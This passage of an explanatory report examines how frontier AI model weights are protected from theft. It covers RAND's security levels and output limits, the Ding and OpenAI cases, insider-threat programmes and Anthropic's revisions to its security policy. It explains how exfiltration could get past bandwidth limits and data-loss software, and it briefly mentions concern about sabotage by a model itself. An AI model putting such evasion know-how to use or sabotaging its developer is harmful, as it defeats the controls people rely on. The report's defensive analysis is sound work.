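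Serving customers is a bigger difficulty. Nevo estimated that ChatGPT had more than 100 million daily users and produced at least 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) a day, or slightly more than a megabit per second. If one installation with a one-terabyte model served all those users, it would use up RAND's yearly allowance in four days. A company could spread the traffic over many installations, each with its own limit, but it would then have to guard many copies of the weights. If it instead set the limit just high enough for its customers, a thief who could replace all of the answers with pieces of the weights would need only 80 days to take the whole model. Users would presumably notice if every answer were replaced, so a real thief would have to use a small share of the traffic and wait longer.

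A thief may not need the whole terabyte. Models often work reasonably well with each weight cut from sixteen bits to four, which reduces the transfer time at one megabit per second from 93 days to 23. Many frontier models are also divided into parts that handle different inputs, and a few of the parts might be enough for a particular crime. RAND advised companies to assume that the useful portion was at most a tenth of the file, which would take nine days to transfer at the same speed.

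RAND's own examples show how easy it is to set a limit too loosely. For the restricted server at SL3, it suggested keeping total output below 1% of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. It also suggested a quota of one gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 researchers. If all 50 used their full quotas, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, 60 times the first limit. A company that relied on the quotas alone would therefore get less protection than the 1% limit provides. To take the full 600 gigabytes, a thief would need to control all 50 accounts, which is unlikely unless the thief has broken into the system that manages them.

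The experts who favoured limits seem right about research, while the sceptics seem right about popular products. Even a very strict limit cannot stop someone from walking out with the disks, so locks and guards are also needed.

### What the experts could not agree on

The experts mostly agreed about weak attackers and ordinary defences. They largely accepted SL1 and SL2 but argued about details at SL3. Several independently stressed that good basic infrastructure matters more than clever additions, because a security team can't monitor or repair systems it doesn't control. The experts also agreed that insiders are a serious danger.

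They disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts that number to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, impossible or not worthwhile. The hypothetical chief executive with fifty trusted employees suggests that the first group had a point about full access. But their argument is much weaker if most people work through interfaces that make copying hard, which is partly why RAND recommended those interfaces.

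The deepest disagreement was over whether any defense could stop states. One camp thought SL3 was enough to stop even the strongest attackers, while some experts thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Nevo rejected both views because states have stolen secrets from many well-defended organizations but have also failed to get some information they badly wanted. He admitted to "huge uncertainty" about where between the two views the truth lies.

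The experts may have differed so much because there is little public evidence about state operations. Security teams see thousands of amateur attacks every year and can learn from them, but they see few state operations, and the most successful of those are never discovered. Specialists who have carried out such operations may know more but usually can't say so in public. RAND found that opinions varied most on subjects that academics rarely study, such as spying by people, physical break-ins and attacks through suppliers. The estimates are therefore weakest for the attackers that worried alignment researchers most.

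The experts even disagreed about what some recommended measures achieve. At SL3, RAND suggested leaving fake copies of the weights where an intruder might find them, so that opening one would set off an alarm, but noted that many experts believe such traps don't work. It also found more agreement on which measures belonged at each level than on which mattered most, which leaves a company that can't afford them all with less guidance on what to adopt first. RAND wrote that costs rise steeply from level to level, but it didn't estimate them.

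### How far to trust the scale

RAND's scores look more precise than they are. Most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND described the results as a rough "center of mass" of opinion, not a true average. The experts gave their own estimates first, but in later rounds they commented on RAND's draft scores, which may have biased their answers towards the draft. The scores don't rest on opinion alone, though, because RAND rejected any claim that an attack was impossible if there was evidence that someone had done it.

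Nobody tested the levels either, and RAND had no group of companies at SL3 and SL4 whose losses it could compare. Nevo said that security specialists have no good way to prove from first principles that a system is secure, so one of the best things a company can do is pay a talented team to try to steal the weights. At SL3, RAND wanted that team to have the system's design, its code and an employee's login. Such a test could reveal weaknesses even in a company that had adopted every measure on the list.

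Companies could also treat the list as an end in itself. RAND anticipated this and wrote that its levels were neither a complete standard nor a set of compliance rules. It expected its advice on AI-specific defences in particular to change quickly.

The scale covers only the secrecy of the weights, not tampering or the theft of training methods. RAND assumed that the thief is a foreign government acting in secret. A company would have a much harder time protecting its weights if its own government might force its way in.

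The scale still caught on, probably because nothing else served the same purpose. In *Security*, a later talk on data centres and model weights published by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, the speaker assumed that most of the audience had read the report. The speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, and said that none of this was public. Outsiders can't check the estimate, but on RAND's scale it means that most developers could not reliably stop a routine operation by a capable state.

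RAND did not say that this was too little, or that GPT-4 or any other model needed SL3 or SL4. It wrote that the levels do not in themselves imply what security is required. That depends on how much damage a particular model could do in the wrong hands, which information security gives no special insight into. RAND left that judgment to the companies and governments that would soon start writing the levels into their policies and laws.

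## Espionage, insiders and the national security case, 2024 and 2025

RAND described in detail how a spy might steal from an AI company, but hardly any cases were publicly known. Two became public in 2024, one at OpenAI and one at Google. Neither thief is known to have taken model weights. Even so, people cited both cases to argue that foreign spies had free access to the leading companies and that governments should treat lab security as a matter of national defence.

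### The intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so the weights were apparently safe. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024, citing two unnamed people, and The Star also ran the story as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

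OpenAI's executives had told staff about the hack in April 2023, about fifteen months before the public found out. They kept the news inside the company because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also thought the hacker was acting alone and knew of no link to any foreign state, so they did not tell the FBI.

OpenAI may have been right that the hacker was a private individual, but the FBI might have had information that the company lacked, and nobody outside the company could check. If OpenAI was right, the intrusion is in one way more worrying, because a private individual usually belongs in one of the two weakest classes of attacker on RAND's scale, and an intelligence service could presumably have got at least as far. The forum also held algorithmic insights, which are useful to a rival even without the weights.

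### The engineer who copied Google's designs

The Google case is much better documented because it went to court. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. In March 2024, prosecutors alleged in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* that he began copying confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year.

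Ding allegedly took confidential material from Google without hacking. He copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Google's data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material leaving the network, did not detect the uploads. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building, which made it look as if he was at work.

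In June 2022 a Chinese start-up offered to make Ding its chief technology officer. He then spent nearly five months in China, where he attended meetings with the start-up's investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company. According to one of its documents, the company only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

On 29 January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict the former Google engineer on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. He had taken more than 2,000 pages about Google's chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The US Department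 of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists no model weights among the material he took.

On 20 August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria called the case a "rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors had won a conviction without enough evidence, according to Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

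Ding could have received up to ten years on each theft count. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

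Advocates of tighter security had cited the case as an example of Chinese espionage, but after the ruling it is better evidence of a more ordinary danger, an employee with legitimate access and plans for a business. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reported that his lawyer told the jury he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. Even if that is true, Google failed to stop him for a year.

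The case also shows that a company could make its weights almost impossible to copy and still lose the plans for the machine that trained them. If a page holds about 3,000 characters, 2,000 pages of text come to six megabytes. RAND's suggested limit for SL4, which was designed to protect weights, would let 50 gigabytes a year leave an installation holding a one-terabyte model. That is more than 8,000 times the size of those pages.

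### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on keeping future AI systems from causing serious harm. After the 2023 intrusion he wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. One unnamed person told Woo and Palazzolo, reporters at The Information, that the company fired him for leaking.

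In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI's human resources department had given him a formal warning after he raised security with the board, and that the company later told him this was one reason for his dismissal, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He also said on the podcast that the department had called his memo "racist" and "unconstructive", Futurism reported. NDTV reported that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He denies that it contained anything sensitive.

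OpenAI told the Times that it appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". It also disputed many of his later claims about its work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, found his story damning if it was true and complete, but warned that it was only one side. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the memo and the document. Even by his own account, Aschenbrenner had shown an internal document to people outside the company, which a stricter security programme would make harder.

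### What "Situational Awareness" argued

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that AI far more capable than people might arrive before 2030. Its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, reverses RAND's priorities. RAND started with weights, partly because they are feasible to protect. Aschenbrenner thought the theft of GPT-4's weights would matter little and that protecting algorithmic insights was more urgent, because companies were already working out the methods they would use to build AGI.

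He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 a year, or 100 over four years. A rival that stole four years of those methods could do as much with one chip as with a hundred without them. He also estimated that US export controls raised China's computing costs only about threefold, so poor security could easily cancel out their effect.

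Weights would matter later, and protecting them would take years of preparation. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, just as its developer was about to use it to improve AI very quickly. The thief could then do the same, and the developer would lose its lead when it most needed time for safety work.

Aschenbrenner thought companies could stop ordinary economic espionage by copying good practice from other industries. Some trading firms, for example, keep their strategies secret even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation. He argued that stopping China's best effort would take government help, isolated data centres, sealed rooms for researchers, and the same protection for the machines that serve customers as for those that train models. He did not claim to know the details and referred readers to RAND. Security specialists had worked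 out most of these measures, and Aschenbrenner, an AI safety researcher, brought them to a much larger audience.

Aschenbrenner's evidence that spies were already succeeding was weaker. He had worked at OpenAI and could point to the Ding case, but he also relied on San Francisco rumours. One unnamed security expert told him that China could probably steal AGI weights even after a private crash programme. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who believed that China was downloading American AI research every night but called this an assumption. Aschenbrenner later turned the essays into an investment thesis for a hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025), so he has a financial interest in his forecasts.

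He predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and no public evidence shows whether he was right. The strength of Chinese models isn't enough to tell, because Chinese companies also develop their own techniques. DeepSeek, for example, published three fairly simple techniques that together made its training more than ten times as efficient. This supports his claim about how valuable an idea can be, but it also shows that a rival may be able to develop such ideas without stealing them.

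### Ladish's guess and Gladstone's unnamed sources

Jeffrey Ladish, who had left Anthropic's security team in 2022, gave a more measured warning at a conference in February 2024, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024). His "informed guess" was that most companies were between SL2 and SL3. He thought they needed SL5, because the strongest states were likely to make the top AI companies a priority target.

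He saw progress. In 2022 Anthropic's security team was just him and one colleague, both part-time. By early 2024 it had a few dozen people, about what RAND asks for at SL3. He also thought theft was one of the more solvable problems in AI safety, because preventing it doesn't require a fundamental scientific discovery.

He worried most about incentives. He guessed that SL5 might take a third of an AI company's budget, and that commercial motives would get companies to SL3, perhaps SL4, but no further. He also warned that spies can bypass a target's strong defenses. China got designs for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property cost more than $50 billion, partly by breaking into less secure contractors and working its way in from there.

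Ladish also connected theft to alignment. OpenAI planned to use AI systems about as capable as people for alignment research, and the plan depended on a careful developer deciding how to use them. A less careful thief could use the same systems to make AI more powerful.

The most alarming claims came from Gladstone AI, an American company that works on AI and national security. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) wrote that all the leading American AI companies were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party had spies or hackers inside them. They based this on more than 100 interviews, and the judgement closely follows that of one unnamed former defence official with counterintelligence experience.

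They also wrote that, according to company insiders, states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. If true, this is far more serious than anything in the public record, but they did not identify the models, the thieves or the dates. One researcher told them that colleagues joked about being the leading Chinese AI lab, which shows that people were worried about theft but doesn't establish that any had occurred.

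The public cases they cited don't prove the claim either. In one, a Chinese hacking group tried to trick OpenAI employees with fraudulent emails. In another, the Ding case, prosecutors later failed to prove a link to the Chinese state. A third was more serious because Chinese state hackers had obtained a Microsoft key that let them read encrypted data on the company's cloud servers, but that attack was not on AI models.

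Harris and Harris's claims deserve some weight. Former spies often can't give their names, and Ladish noted that most of the targets in leaked NSA records had never appeared in public reports of hacking. The claims are a good reason for the government to investigate, though a poor basis for estimating how many models have been stolen.

### Intelligence veterans join

In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board and its new Safety and Security Committee. Nakasone, a retired army general, had run both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, until that February, according to Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*. Those jobs would have taught him a great deal about what a state can do to a company's network. But a director oversees executives and doesn't run the security team, and there is little public evidence of what he changed.

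Other veterans had already advised from outside. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, had helped RAND with its study. Gladstone interviewed former government hackers and special forces soldiers, who visited data centres with its team.

Harris and Harris complained that AI companies got no regular warnings from intelligence agencies, and asked the government to declassify useful warnings faster. By August 2026 the White House had promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

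### How an insider threat programme works

Much of what the veterans recommended comes from governments' long experience with employees who might be spies. RAND called for some of these measures from SL3 upwards. A programme starts by screening candidates before they are hired. Harris and Harris wanted investigators to ask where a candidate's family lives and where the candidate has travelled, and to check the answers against other sources. They thought the ordinary US clearance process was too slow for this and missed a lot, including information anyone could find online.

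The next step is to give people only the access their work requires, and to remove it when they change jobs, a practice called least access or least privilege. Ding needed to know about some of the data centre software because he wrote it. A manager should have to say whether he also needed so much detail about the chips.

Compartments apply the same idea to knowledge. The company divides a project into parts, and people on one part don't learn the secrets of another. Aschenbrenner thought only dozens of people at a company needed the details of any particular breakthrough, although many more might need the general idea. If the company keeps to these limits, a spy in one compartment learns little about the others, and investigators have fewer suspects after a leak.

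Anthropic and RAND had both recommended two-person approval for actions that could do the most damage, such as copying weights or changing the code that protects them. Aschenbrenner wanted several people to sign off before anyone could run any code, which would be much more disruptive.

Monitoring is meant to catch theft that gets past these barriers. Software that inspects files can miss disguised ones, as it did with Ding, so a good programme compares several kinds of record. If an employee's badge opens a door in California while their laptop connects from Beijing, the system should raise an alarm, even if each record looks normal by itself. Monthly totals of copied files can also reveal somebody who copies only a few at a time.

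The last part is reporting. Employees have to declare outside jobs, and they need an easy way to raise concerns about a colleague. Ding allegedly hid two jobs, and the person who scanned his badge could have asked why. The programme also needs trained people to investigate reports, because many will have innocent explanations.

These protections work better for files than for ideas. Researchers told Harris and Harris that an expert could explain some algorithmic insights to another expert in ten minutes, and that a single insight might make training ten times cheaper. Companies can also acquire ideas by hiring the experts who have them. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, wrote to nearly everyone credited on Google's Gemini paper offering a senior job. His proposed response included reducing employees' freedom to leave, which would place a heavy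 burden on people who have done nothing wrong.

### What it costs

*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that protecting against attacks by states would slow safety research a lot, along with research on making AI more capable. Interpretability researchers would probably be slowed more than most. Harris and Harris also expected delays, and proposed that companies build tools to make secure work more convenient, perhaps with government subsidies.

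Monitoring can damage trust even when it works well. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, two of them spies, and its monitoring system flags 90 per cent of spies and 1 per cent of honest employees each year. It will flag about 20 honest people and about two spies. If managers treat everyone flagged as a spy, they will be wrong more than nine times in ten, and other employees will learn to keep quiet about foreign relatives and money troubles.

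The files that screening produces are also dangerous if stolen. Ladish described how Chinese hackers stole 22 million US government personnel records. Applicants for security clearances had listed their debts, relationships and foreign contacts, which a blackmailer could use. An AI company that collects the same information has to guard it as carefully as its models.

#### Foreign-born staff

The heaviest burden may fall on people born abroad, especially in China. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading American AI companies were foreign-born. By some measures, China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers. Federal and California law prohibit OpenAI from refusing to employ people because of their nationality. Its head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that the company needed "the best and brightest minds" despite the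 risks.

Harris and Harris say that Chinese intelligence pressures people through relatives in China, beginning with small punishments such as worse healthcare. Several former officials told them that it chooses targets by ethnicity, so it also approaches American citizens. This is a serious problem if it is as common as they say, but the people under pressure are victims first, and a company that treats them as suspects gives them a reason to hide threats it needs to know about.

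Nationality is also a crude guide to who might be a spy. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, was an American. The warning signs in Ding's case were his actions, such as taking a second job and copying files he had no reason to move. A programme that looks for such behaviour can treat everyone alike and would also catch American spies.

#### Whistleblowing

A system built to catch leaks will also catch people who report wrongdoing. *OpenAI #8* describes the "right to warn" letter, which current and former employees of AI companies published in June 2024 to ask for a way to act if their employers endangered safety. It came during a dispute over agreements that barred people leaving OpenAI from criticizing it. The signatories accepted that companies have to protect trade secrets, so their request was compatible with a good deal of security.

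It is hard to decide who may hear a concern that involves a secret. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that companies were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. If that is true, security rules were keeping information from the officials who would have to act on a warning. An obvious remedy is to name people outside management, such as a regulator with security clearance, whom any employee can tell without being punished. This would not help someone who thinks the public should know, and companies and governments will keep disagreeing with such people about which secrets are legitimate.

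### Does the security argument feed a race?

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's account of a contest between nations makes that contest more likely. In the essay's view, officials who come to see AI mainly as a threat to their nation will turn to military measures and neglect dangers that all countries share.

Aschenbrenner thought the "saving grace" was that China's leaders probably did not yet believe in AGI, and so had not put their best spies on it. But he wrote this in a viral essay whose main message was that AGI would decide the balance of military power. Ladish and Heim had already pointed out that a government's willingness to attack depends on what its officials believe.

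Harris and Harris went further and wanted an American project to include operations to disrupt similar projects abroad. A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to start a secret project and spy on the American one. Such operations also aren't necessary for protecting weights, since a company can improve its own security without anyone sabotaging a foreign laboratory.

Aschenbrenner replied that theft makes the race worse. A lead of one or two years leaves time to get safety right, he argued, but there would be no time if theft cut that lead to one or two months. In response to the complaint that security slows companies down, he argued that if each company lost 10 per cent of its speed, the country would still keep 90 per cent of its progress as an advantage, while without security it might keep none.

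His numbers can be used to calculate when security is worth the slowdown. A company that is 12 months ahead and accepts the 10 per cent slowdown makes 10.8 months of progress in a year while its rival makes 12, so it loses 1.2 months of its lead. If a theft let the rival catch up, the company would lose all 12. On average, security therefore preserves more of the lead than it gives up if it reduces the yearly chance of such a theft by more than ten percentage points. With a lead of only three months, it would have to reduce the chance by more than forty.

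The reply is therefore strong for a company with a long lead and much weaker in a close race. It also depends on the leader spending its extra time on safety. A company might instead use that time to build something more powerful, which would be harder for outsiders to notice if the project were secret.

Secrecy has slowed a rival before. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite might work in a nuclear reactor. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly and had no published result to check his own against, so the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner thinks that choice doomed the project. But Soviet spies still got into the American atomic bomb project despite its secrecy.

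Whether security concentrates power depends largely on what a company keeps secret. A company that protects only its weights can still publish what a model can do, how it behaved in tests, and what rules govern its use. Protecting algorithmic insights is more restrictive, because it limits what researchers can publish and whom they can talk to. A government project behind military security would be the most restrictive, and Yudkowsky had doubted in 2017 that anyone could trust the people in charge of one. Harris and Harris shared some of that concern, and wanted something like the chain of command for nuclear weapons so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked.

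### Keeping thieves out while letting rivals look in

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes a different approach and treats some foreign spying as useful. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time. They compare AI with nuclear weapons and expect that a state trying to dominate the world through AI will provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project, by hacking its training runs or even bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think fear of it could keep every state from trying.

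The threat only works if rivals can see what a state is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend "transparency into datacenters" and list cyber espionage as one way to detect a dangerous project. They also say that states must protect the weights of the most advanced models from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states.

The two aims are compatible up to a point. A rival can learn a lot from a data centre's size and electricity use, or from agreed inspections, without copying any weights. But a spy with enough network access to disrupt a training run may well be able to steal the model too. And if a company reached SL5, with its models on an isolated network that the strongest states could not enter, it would shut out the rivals whose ability to interfere is supposed to keep the peace. Those rivals might then assume the worst and attack the data centre.

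Aschenbrenner's plan and this one thus conflict at the highest level of security, although both call for much better protection than companies had. Inspections could reduce this conflict if inspectors could confirm how a project was using its chips without learning its methods. But rivals would have to agree to inspections, and a government that believes it is winning has little reason to agree.

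## Security levels in company policies and law, 2025 and 2026

RAND left companies and governments to decide how much security a particular model needs. When Anthropic made that decision for Claude Opus 4, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On 22 May 2025 it released the model under the ASL-3 safeguards it had promised in 2023. It called this a precaution, and said it might return to weaker safeguards if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

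### What ASL-3 security covers

Anthropic set out the new measures in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The standard requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it lists include hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, ordinary employees, and state-sponsored hackers who use broad, untargeted techniques.

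The standard does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or the roughly ten well-resourced groups that the 2023 policy also excluded. It also excludes insiders who work for a state and insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process model weights.

ASL-3 doesn't match any single RAND level. It covers organized criminals and industrial spies, who belong to RAND's OC3, the class that SL3 should stop. But OC3 also includes insiders, so ASL-3 is roughly SL3 without protection against the employees closest to the weights. It also doesn't promise to stop a routine operation by a capable state, which RAND classes as OC4. Anthropic's reason is that the model should add little to such states' ability to do harm. This is a fair point about weapons, since a state that can run such an operation can also hire biologists. It doesn't address a state that wants the model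 for other purposes, or one that lets a copy escape.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Its systems now enforce the two-party control it recommended in 2023, so no employee can access the weights without a colleague's approval. Employees must also plug in a physical security key. Staff computers run only approved programs. Changes to the most sensitive code need extra reviews and a cryptographic signature, and Claude helps review the routine changes. Just over 5 per cent of employees worked on security or closely related work, about the share RAND calls for at SL3.

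Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, an idea that RAND's experts had argued about more than any other. It called its limits "preliminary" and expected to tighten them. Setting them had already been useful, because Anthropic first had to work out how data was leaving its systems. It published no figure, so outsiders cannot compare its limits with RAND's suggestion of 5 per cent of the weights a year. It also said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

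### The change eight days earlier

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic had changed a footnote. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from ASL-3. The new footnote excluded every insider working for a state, and every "sophisticated" insider, which it defined as someone who has, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Anthropic described this as a "minor revision".

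Critics thought the exception might cover many employees. Anthropic had not said how many could request such access, and they might include most of its technical staff. Hackers also commonly get into a company by taking over an employee's account, so it is hard to be highly protected against organized crime while making no promise about the employees with the most useful accounts. The timing also looked bad, because Anthropic was supposed to have ASL-3 security in place as soon as it could not rule out that a model needed it. The change suggested that Anthropic might not have met the older wording, though no public evidence settles whether it had.

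Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log, reprinted in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons danger that ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. That is more likely through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal the model, so they add little to the risk. For models that can do AI research, Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

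The first reason is reasonable if the thief keeps the copy private, but it fails if the thief publishes it, since a single torrent made LLaMA available to everyone. The second is weaker because a rival developer would have good reason to steal a model that can do a junior researcher's job, yet ASL-3 was supposed to be enough for such models until they could dramatically speed up AI progress. The critics' case is therefore stronger for later models than for Opus 4.

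The employees covered by the exclusion can request access, but they still need a second person's approval. Anthropic kept this rule, which should also stop many hijacked accounts, but no longer promises that it will work.

### Who counts as an insider?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their own cloud customers, so copies of its weights are in many of their data centres. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka (2025), who runs the forum LessWrong, noted that ASL-3 is supposed to stop corporate espionage teams. But if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, he argued, the company's own team could walk up to the machines and alter the records of who had been there. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

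Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in its partners' data centres and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, who had moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, replied that the threat was outside the policy, because the May footnote excluded insiders and people at a partner company could count as insiders. Habryka had taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, as had everyone he asked outside the company.

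Habryka had assumed that the footnote excluded 50 to 100 people, and he thought Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000. If each person has a one in a thousand chance of being willing to steal the weights, the chance that a group includes at least one such person is about 7 per cent for 75 people and about 92 per cent for 2,500. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access, and Habryka answered that a thief only needs to be able to reach the machine.

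They were closer on the danger itself. Habryka saw about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would try such a theft within a year, and did not think Anthropic was being especially reckless. Karnofsky thought executives were unlikely to approve one unless AI became far more capable. They mainly disagreed about what Anthropic had promised, even though its policy named the attackers. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording. He also concluded that so much detail was probably a bad idea, because nobody could know in advance which measures would matter most.

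### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Karnofsky led the next rewrite, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

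Anthropic unilaterally promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, Anthropic would extend the same protections to more kinds of use. If AI could automate the work of a top research team, Anthropic would complete research projects on extreme security and keep central records of all critical AI development. It would use AI to search those records for signs of theft or sabotage.

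The recommendations to the industry call for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for both of the more dangerous kinds of model. Under its old policy, Anthropic had presented this kind of protection as its own obligation. The recommendations also cover the insiders Anthropic excluded in 2025. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to show that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access, including a chief executive, could not use the model to help cause a catastrophe.

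Anthropic (2026) explained that the risk to society depends on every developer, and that if a careful company stopped to improve its security while others carried on, the careless ones would set the pace. It also cited RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. That is good evidence against promising SL5, but the level Anthropic moved into its recommendations is SL4, which RAND thought would be very hard to reach but did not call impossible.

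Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first, but they came to think it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. The old policy already let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections. It also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would require expensive security measures. Williams and Freund still worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

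Karnofsky similarly wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, although readers could easily have thought it had bound itself. Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

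Anthropic's policy has become harder to check with each major version. The 2023 version listed specific measures, such as storing the weights centrally. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced most of them with a required outcome, protection against named attackers. For future models it now recommends a "strong argument" that theft will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. An outsider with access could quickly confirm whether the weights are stored centrally, but judging such an argument takes expertise and a good deal of secret information.

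#### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic kept some commitments that could require it to delay. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that can automate research, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

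These clauses are sensible in principle, but companies keep their security details secret, so Anthropic will rarely have strong evidence about all its competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies.

#### Goals without penalties

Anthropic now relies on a public list of goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, for security beyond ASL-3. It calls the goals ambitious but achievable, grades itself on them and can change them. The main security goal is to complete a strong majority of a set of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to this goal because it was building its own.

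According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company planned in the spring of 2026 to finish a first study of isolated networks and other extreme security measures by 15 May. It moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on general improvements first, and said it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such security would reduce productivity, but had done little work on the matching physical controls. It judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goal.

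Outsiders can learn more from this record than from most companies' promises, including that the work was late and why. However, Anthropic thinks its systems might automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027. In that case, Anthropic would reach the threshold for which it recommends SL4 several months before its own deadline for the general improvements.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

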